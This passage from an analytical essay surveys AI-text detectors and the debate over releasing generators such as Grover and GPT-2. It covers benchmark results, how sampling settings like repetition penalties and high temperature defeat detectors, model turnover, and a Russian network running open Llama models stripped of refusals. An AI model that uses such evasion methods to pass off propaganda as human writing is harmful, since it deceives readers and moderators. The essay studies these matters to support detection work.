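| Binoculars | 68.9% | 99.6% | 91.9% | 62.3% | 79.6% |
| GPTZero | 38.8% | 99.4% | 97.1% | 28.9% | 66.5% |
| Originality | 99.1% | 98.2% | 89.9% | 71.0% | 85.0% |

OpenAI's detector was still excellent on GPT-2, the only generator it had trained on, but caught only a third of GPT-4's text. GPTZero, a commercial product, caught nearly everything from the chatbots of the day but missed most text from GPT-2, which anyone could still download. Binoculars, which needs no detection training, compares the probabilities two pretrained models give to a text. It did well on several generators its designers had not tuned it for.

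Sampling settings mattered as much as the generator. Dugan's team found that a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared in the text, cut detection by up to 38 percentage points. On news, Binoculars caught all of GPT-4's articles when GPT-4 always chose the most likely token, but only 0.1% of Mistral's when Mistral used plain sampling with the penalty. An average over generators and settings can hide such failures.

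### Sampling settings in 2025

The generators in these studies are now several years old, but detectors still had trouble with sampling settings in 2025. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) generated text from one model, Llama-3.2-3B, under 37 settings. They varied top-k, top-p, the repetition penalty and the temperature T, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/T before the generator picks one. Temperatures above 1 make unlikely tokens more common. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on text from one kind of setting and tested it on the others.

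| Training text | Plain sampling | Top-p | Temperature above 1 | Repetition penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 96% | 87% | 99% | 99% |
| Top-p | 77% | 93% | 61% | 65% |
| Temperature above 1 | 61% | 52% | 95% | 88% |
| Repetition penalty | 70% | 57% | 98% | 96% |
| Mixture of all settings | 95% | 96% | 98% | 98% |

The pattern resembles OpenAI's 2019 results, in which changing the sampling method could reduce a near-perfect detector's accuracy to chance. A detector trained on high-temperature text has presumably learned to look for too many odd words, but top-p text has too few. The remedy, training on a mixture of settings, is also the same, and it brought accuracy to at least 95% on every setting tested.

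But the mixture did not help with unfamiliar human writing. When Dubois and colleagues replaced the BBC articles in the test set with human news articles from another collection, average accuracy dropped to 72%. The detector had apparently learned the traits of its own human examples more than those of human writing in general. Grover's many false alarms on political news in 2020 may have had a similar cause.

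They also tested Binoculars and a similar method, Fast-DetectGPT, under ideal conditions, using the generator itself as one of the detector's two models. On top-p text at p = 0.9, Binoculars had an AUC of 0.97. With a repetition penalty of only 1.05, this fell to 0.07. An AUC that far below 0.5 means that machine text was getting the high scores that normally indicate human text, and a second threshold for suspiciously high scores could fix that. Fast-DetectGPT fell to 0.44, which means that its scores for the two kinds of text overlapped. Access to the generator's exact probabilities therefore didn't protect the detectors against a change in how it picked its tokens. Averaging the probabilities over all 37 settings, the nearest equivalent to training on a mixture, barely helped.

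High temperatures and strong repetition penalties can help text evade detectors, but they often produced nonsense that a reader would notice. Milder changes also made detection less accurate. Binoculars' AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.64 when the k in top-k sampling rose from 10 to 1,000, which one would expect if detection depends partly on the absence of unlikely words.

In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, Basani and Chen (2025) used the same idea more deliberately. Their detector, DivEye, measures how improbable each token is under an ordinary pretrained model and trains a small classifier on nine statistics of how that improbability varies through the text. They report that it beats detectors that need no training by up to 33.2% and generalises well to unfamiliar generators. DivEye relies on human writing being more erratic than machine writing, so sampling settings that add unlikely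 tokens might defeat it too.

### New generators in 2026

Most people now use models without ever adjusting the sampling, so the bigger problem for detectors is that developers keep releasing new versions. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, took 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018. They had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, reduce each abstract to its key points and write a new one from them. They trained RoBERTa detectors on the results and set the threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts. Rewriting abstracts differs from writing news to a headline, and the study included no models from Anthropic or Google, but it is the most current test of how detectors transfer over time.

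OpenAI's GPT-2 detector and three other public detectors, which were not trained on this material, missed more than two-thirds of every version's rewrites. Detectors trained on the version they were screening caught a median of 99.9%. When Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors only on a developer's earlier versions, they caught at least 85% of the rewrites from 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors. The exceptions were GPT-5, at 26.6%, and Muse-Glimmer, the first open-weight model in Meta's Muse family, at 3.8%.

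So detectors mostly transfer to new versions of a generator, but they fail on some releases. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) reports a similar pattern for student essays. It found that detectors for older models often perform poorly on newer ones, but that transfer is strong in both directions among some related GPT models. Sharing a developer doesn't guarantee transfer. A detector trained on GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, while one trained on GPT-4 caught 0.2% of those by GPT-5.4. Detectors trained on the latest OpenAI versions also failed on an older model, catching at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

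Differences in vocabulary did predict transfer. Nakajima and Mizuno compared the word frequencies of each pair of versions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical frequencies and 1 for texts with no words in common. Transfer was worse between versions with greater divergence, with a rank correlation of −0.85. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer diverged most from their nearest predecessors. A screener could therefore measure a new model's vocabulary to judge whether a detector needs retraining, although a correlation within one set of abstracts may not hold for other kinds of text.

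Retraining on the new version usually restores detection. Detectors trained on a developer's current and earlier versions together caught a median of 99.3% of rewrites. Covering all developers with one detector is harder. A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 versions had a median miss rate of 2.8%, but it missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, while a detector trained on Muse-Glimmer alone caught 97.4%. The mixture included only about 140 Muse-Glimmer rewrites, but training on all the available rewrites still left the miss rate at 38%.

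The alternative is to run 23 specialised detectors side by side and flag an abstract if any of them does. This caught 98.6% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, but the false alarms added up, and the system flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. Raising the thresholds to bring false alarms back to about 1% made the system miss one in six of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites again.

The same trade-off applies to commercial detectors. Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram, which NeurIPS used in 2026 to screen one of its tracks, rejecting 178 submissions without review. Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, a far lower rate than any detector from 2019 could achieve. Even when only rewrites it called fully human-written counted as misses, Pangram missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. The company retired that version on September 30, 2026, shortly after the test.

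## Does releasing a generator help defenders?

Detectors often fail on an unfamiliar generator until someone retrains them on its output. This complicates the argument Zellers drew from Grover in 2019, that researchers should release strong generators because defenders need them. But he also had reasons for release other than Grover's accuracy.

### The case for release

In his essay for The Gradient, Zellers argued that Grover and GPT-2 were not yet good enough to do much damage. A news article runs to several paragraphs and draws on a lot of knowledge about the world, which makes a machine's mistakes easier to spot. Propaganda also has to stay on message, and Grover needed much human direction for that.

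Keeping the model private would not have stopped a determined adversary either. Zellers put the cost of the largest Grover at $35,000, presumably $25,000 for training plus the $10,000 his team spent collecting data. He expected a serious adversary to ignore Grover's weights and train a significantly larger model. Researchers therefore needed a strong generator to study before that happened. He considered letting them query a model without seeing its weights, but thought this would either fail to prevent misuse or hamper research on defences.

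Grover was also a detector. Zellers and colleagues wrote that if generators stay private, "there will be little recourse against adversarial attacks". They suggested that platforms scan news articles with a group of generators, much as YouTube scans uploaded videos for pornography, and that people check the results in case the system flags real news.

On this view, releasing a generator adds little risk, because the people who could do real harm with it can already build their own. Release also gives every defender a realistic attack to study and a working detector.

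The team was more cautious than this suggests. It published the smaller Grovers openly but vetted everyone who applied for Grover-Mega, and over 30 research teams received it. Zellers disliked the vetting, which took a lot of time and followed rules his team had made up alone. He wanted the research community to agree on norms, perhaps by having reviewers vote on whether to release a model's weights. In September 2019, the team dropped the application form and let anyone download Grover-Mega, reasoning that other large models were public by then. On its project site, *Grover*, the team still warned that both missed fakes and false alarms have serious consequences.

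### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI agreed that release had benefits, but replied in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that it also enables misuse and that "defenses are not impenetrable". OpenAI sorted likely misusers into people with little skill or money, people who can program well enough to build something like a spambot, and well-funded groups such as state-backed ones. Zellers's point about cheap replication applies mainly to the well-funded groups. For everyone else, the $35,000 and expertise needed to train a model are obstacles that a free download removes.

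Eric Zelikman, then a Stanford student, raised another problem in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He worried less about long articles than about floods of short comments that make an opinion look popular. Zellers's reassurance about length doesn't apply to such comments, and detectors are less accurate on short texts. Zelikman would have given GPT-2 to non-profit institutions under contract for specific research, which is close to how Zellers's team first handled Grover-Mega. He conceded that governments and large companies could still build their own version.

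OpenAI released the weights of the largest GPT-2 model that November, and said one reason was "to facilitate detection of outputs of GPT‑2 models". It also published its detector, while acknowledging that adversaries could use it to practise evasion. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it thought motivated people could replicate the model anyway. Its remaining practical disagreement with Zellers was mainly about how long to wait before releasing a model.

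### Detecting a generator that nobody released

Zellers expected serious adversaries to train their own models. This is a problem for his argument, because a released Grover helps detect those models only if its detection ability transfers to them. The paper's conclusion describes Grover as effective "even when the generator is much larger", but the smallest Grover scored only 71% against Grover-Mega, a model from the same family that is twelve times its size.

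Some early evidence suggested that Grover's detector could also work on text from another model family. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) reports that the public Grover-Mega detector, without retraining, distinguished text generated by the largest GPT-2 model from human-written web pages with 90% accuracy. That is not far below the 96% Zellers reported for GPT-2 news. Grover caught 98% of the GPT-2 texts, but its precision of 84% implies that it also flagged about 19% of the human ones. Retraining on GPT-2 examples raised accuracy to 94%.

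Grover could recognise text from GPT-2, an unfamiliar generator of its own size and architecture, but it raised many false alarms. It did much worse on text from CTEC's extremist models and in later benchmarks. An adversary's larger, private model would probably be more like those harder cases than like GPT-2.

The low cost of replicating Grover also weakens the claim that defenders depend on its release. If an adversary can afford to train a similar model, so can a large platform. University researchers and small newsrooms gain more from a free model, though they still need examples of text from whatever model the adversary is using.

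### Weights or samples?

Defenders may be able to train a detector with only a generator's output. In May 2019, OpenAI published sample texts from all four sizes of GPT-2 while withholding the weights of the two largest. OpenAI trained its RoBERTa detector on such samples, without using GPT-2's probabilities. Nakajima and Mizuno later trained detectors the same way on rewrites by GPT-5, whose weights are not public.

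However, a fixed set of samples covers only the subjects and sampling settings that the developer chose, and detectors can fail when either changes. With the weights, a defender can generate text at any setting or fine-tune the model on extremist writing to see what someone misusing it might produce. This is a good reason to give defenders the weights of a model that adversaries already have, but a weaker reason to release one that adversaries can't otherwise get, since they couldn't fine-tune it without the weights.

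Zellers gets more support from Binoculars, the detector that uses two pretrained models and no detection training. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, started from the problem that machine text isn't always predictable. Ask GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, and the answer will look improbable to any model that hasn't seen the request. Binoculars corrects for this with a ratio:

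B = log PPL / log X-PPL

log PPL = −(1/L) · Σᵢ log p₁(xᵢ)

log X-PPL = −(1/L) · Σᵢ Σᵥ p₁(v) · log p₂(v)

L is the number of tokens, p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities at each position given the preceding text, and v runs over every possible next token. The numerator measures how surprising the actual tokens are. The denominator measures how surprising one model's predictions are to the other, giving a baseline for that passage. A strange subject raises both, so it changes the ratio less than it changes the numerator. Human text scores around 1, and Binoculars flags anything below about 0.9, including the capybara passage, which scored 0.73.

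Binoculars used two open Falcon models, each with 7 billion parameters, to detect over 90% of ChatGPT's text at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. It also detected about 90% of a collection of GPT-4 answers. The weights of both generators were private, so public models helped outsiders detect text from closed ones, much as Zellers had hoped.

But the public models didn't have to be the strongest available, or good at writing fake news. Falcon is a general-purpose model, and Mireshghallah's group found that much smaller models can work nearly as well. Hans and colleagues also tested only ordinary use and offered no guarantee against "a motivated adversary", which is the case Zellers cared about. Dubois's team showed that a mild repetition penalty is enough to disrupt the method. Binoculars also missed much of the machine text in languages such as Urdu and Bulgarian, although it rarely flagged human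 writing in them.

### False alarms

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when machine-written articles are rare, as in the earlier example of 100 among 10,000. If a share r of articles is machine-written, and the detector catches a share t of those and wrongly flags a share f of the human ones, then

share of flags that are correct = rt / (rt + (1 − r)f)

The earlier example assumed equal error rates on both kinds of article, but the Grover paper gives one overall accuracy figure, not a separate error rate for each kind. The table below compares that example with a detector that has the same accuracy on a balanced test but fewer false alarms, and with the rates reported for Binoculars.

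| Detector | Machine articles caught | Human articles flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% accurate, equal error rates | 92 of 100 | 792 of 9,900 | 10% |
| 92% accurate, catches 85% and flags 1% of human text | 85 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 46% |
| Binoculars, catches 90% and flags 0.01% of human text | 90 of 100 | about 1 of 9,900 | 99% |

The detector in the last row catches slightly fewer machine-written articles than the one in the first, but it is far more useful to a moderator. The argument for release relies on accuracy in a balanced test, which hides this difference. The Binoculars row probably overstates how well that detector would work on a real platform, because a false-alarm rate measured on one collection of human writing may not hold for another, and Grover's did not.

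### Machine-written news that is true

A moderator still can't tell from a correct flag whether an article is false. Schuster and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Grover-Mega to separate truth from falsehood in text that a language model had written or altered.

In one experiment, researchers gave Grover's generator CNN articles with questions about them, then labelled its answers true or false by hand. The detector told true answers from false ones with 71% accuracy, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. Some of that success came from length, since longer answers had more chances to include a false statement. On false answers of up to ten words, accuracy fell to 62%. A person doing the same task did about as well as the detector, with an F1 of 0.68 to its 0.71, while a second person who could look things up reached 0.84.

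In another experiment, they reversed statements in New York Times articles by deleting some instances of "not" or "no" and inserting others where they were most plausible according to GPT-2. The detector's accuracy was 53% with two changes, barely better than guessing, and 65% with ten. Yet when the task was to tell human from machine writing, fine-tuned Grover had 95% accuracy in recognising articles with a single machine-written sentence at the end.

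The negation test is a little unfair to Grover because people wrote nearly every word of the altered articles. The experiment with CNN articles is stronger evidence. A language model writes true and false sentences in much the same style, so a detector that relies on style has little basis for telling them apart. Schuster's group concluded that labeling text as machine-written would become less informative as honest writers started using the same tools.

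Many newspapers now publish machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran the detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It labelled 9.1% of them as partly or wholly machine-written. Among topics, weather had the highest share, at 27.7%. The share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. A platform that treated machine authorship as a sign of disinformation would therefore flag thousands of local weather reports and other ordinary stories.

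Some of the researchers work for Pangram's developer, but false alarms are unlikely to explain the result. The company reports a false-alarm rate of about 0.001% on news, and an outside study found 0.08%. At the higher rate, Pangram would wrongly flag about 150 articles in a collection this size, and it flagged about 17,000. This is a good use for a detector, since errors that would be serious in an accusation against one reporter are tolerable in an estimate of how common machine writing is. Russell and colleagues say they don't assert who or what wrote any particular article.

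They also found that articles Pangram labelled as machine-written were 8.2 times as likely to contain invented claims as those it labelled human. So machine authorship may be a good reason to check an article's facts, though it is weak evidence of whether anyone meant to deceive.

### Open models in a real influence operation

Zellers expected serious adversaries to train their own generators, but at least one appears to have downloaded an existing model. According to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the covert Russian network CopyCop set up at least 300 websites in the first nine months of 2025, many posing as local news outlets. The security company found evidence that CopyCop writes articles with models on its own servers, probably two versions of Meta's openly released 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Other developers had modified both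 so that they no longer refuse requests. Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for the servers.

This counts against the idea that release makes no difference to well-funded adversaries. Training a competitive model costs far more now than it did in 2019, and a free one may be good enough. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) points out that small open models are also attractive because people can run them in secret, whereas the company behind an online service can watch what its users do. None of this shows that releasing Grover did any harm, since Llama 3 is a much more capable model.

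CopyCop's benefit from its generator is harder to judge. Recorded Future examined 35 CopyCop sites aimed at Americans and found that 29 had only republished rewritten news. The network's more damaging stories relied on forged documents, staged interviews and deepfake videos. The machine-written articles mainly make the sites look like working newspapers, but also let the network publish in languages it had not used before, such as Turkish and Swahili.

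Recorded Future linked many of the sites through shared servers, domains registered in batches and throwaway email addresses. OpenAI had predicted in 2019 that such metadata would remain central to fighting disinformation, no matter how well detectors worked.

Open weights have also helped the people investigating CopyCop. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 French articles from 84 CopyCop sites and tested which models might have written them. They assumed that a language model asked to rewrite a text will change machine writing less than human writing. They had seven open models rewrite the CopyCop articles and 2,385 articles from the French press, then measured how much of each text the models left unchanged.

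All three suspected Llama models changed the CopyCop articles less, as Recorded Future's account predicts. Mistral and a model derived from it did too, although nobody had suspected them, and Mistral showed the largest difference. Google's Gemma changed the CopyCop articles more, and Alibaba's Qwen showed no significant difference. The results are consistent with Llama 3 but don't single it out, and other differences between propaganda and mainstream news could also affect how much a model rewrites. Still, the researchers could test the suspected models directly because anyone can download them.

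The clearest evidence of machine authorship did not require the right generator. On 50 of the 84 sites, Icard and colleagues found apparent traces of the operators' instructions in the published text. One article ended with the model's ten-point checklist, which marked as done the instructions to condemn Emmanuel Macron, praise Vladimir Putin and remove all mention of other media.
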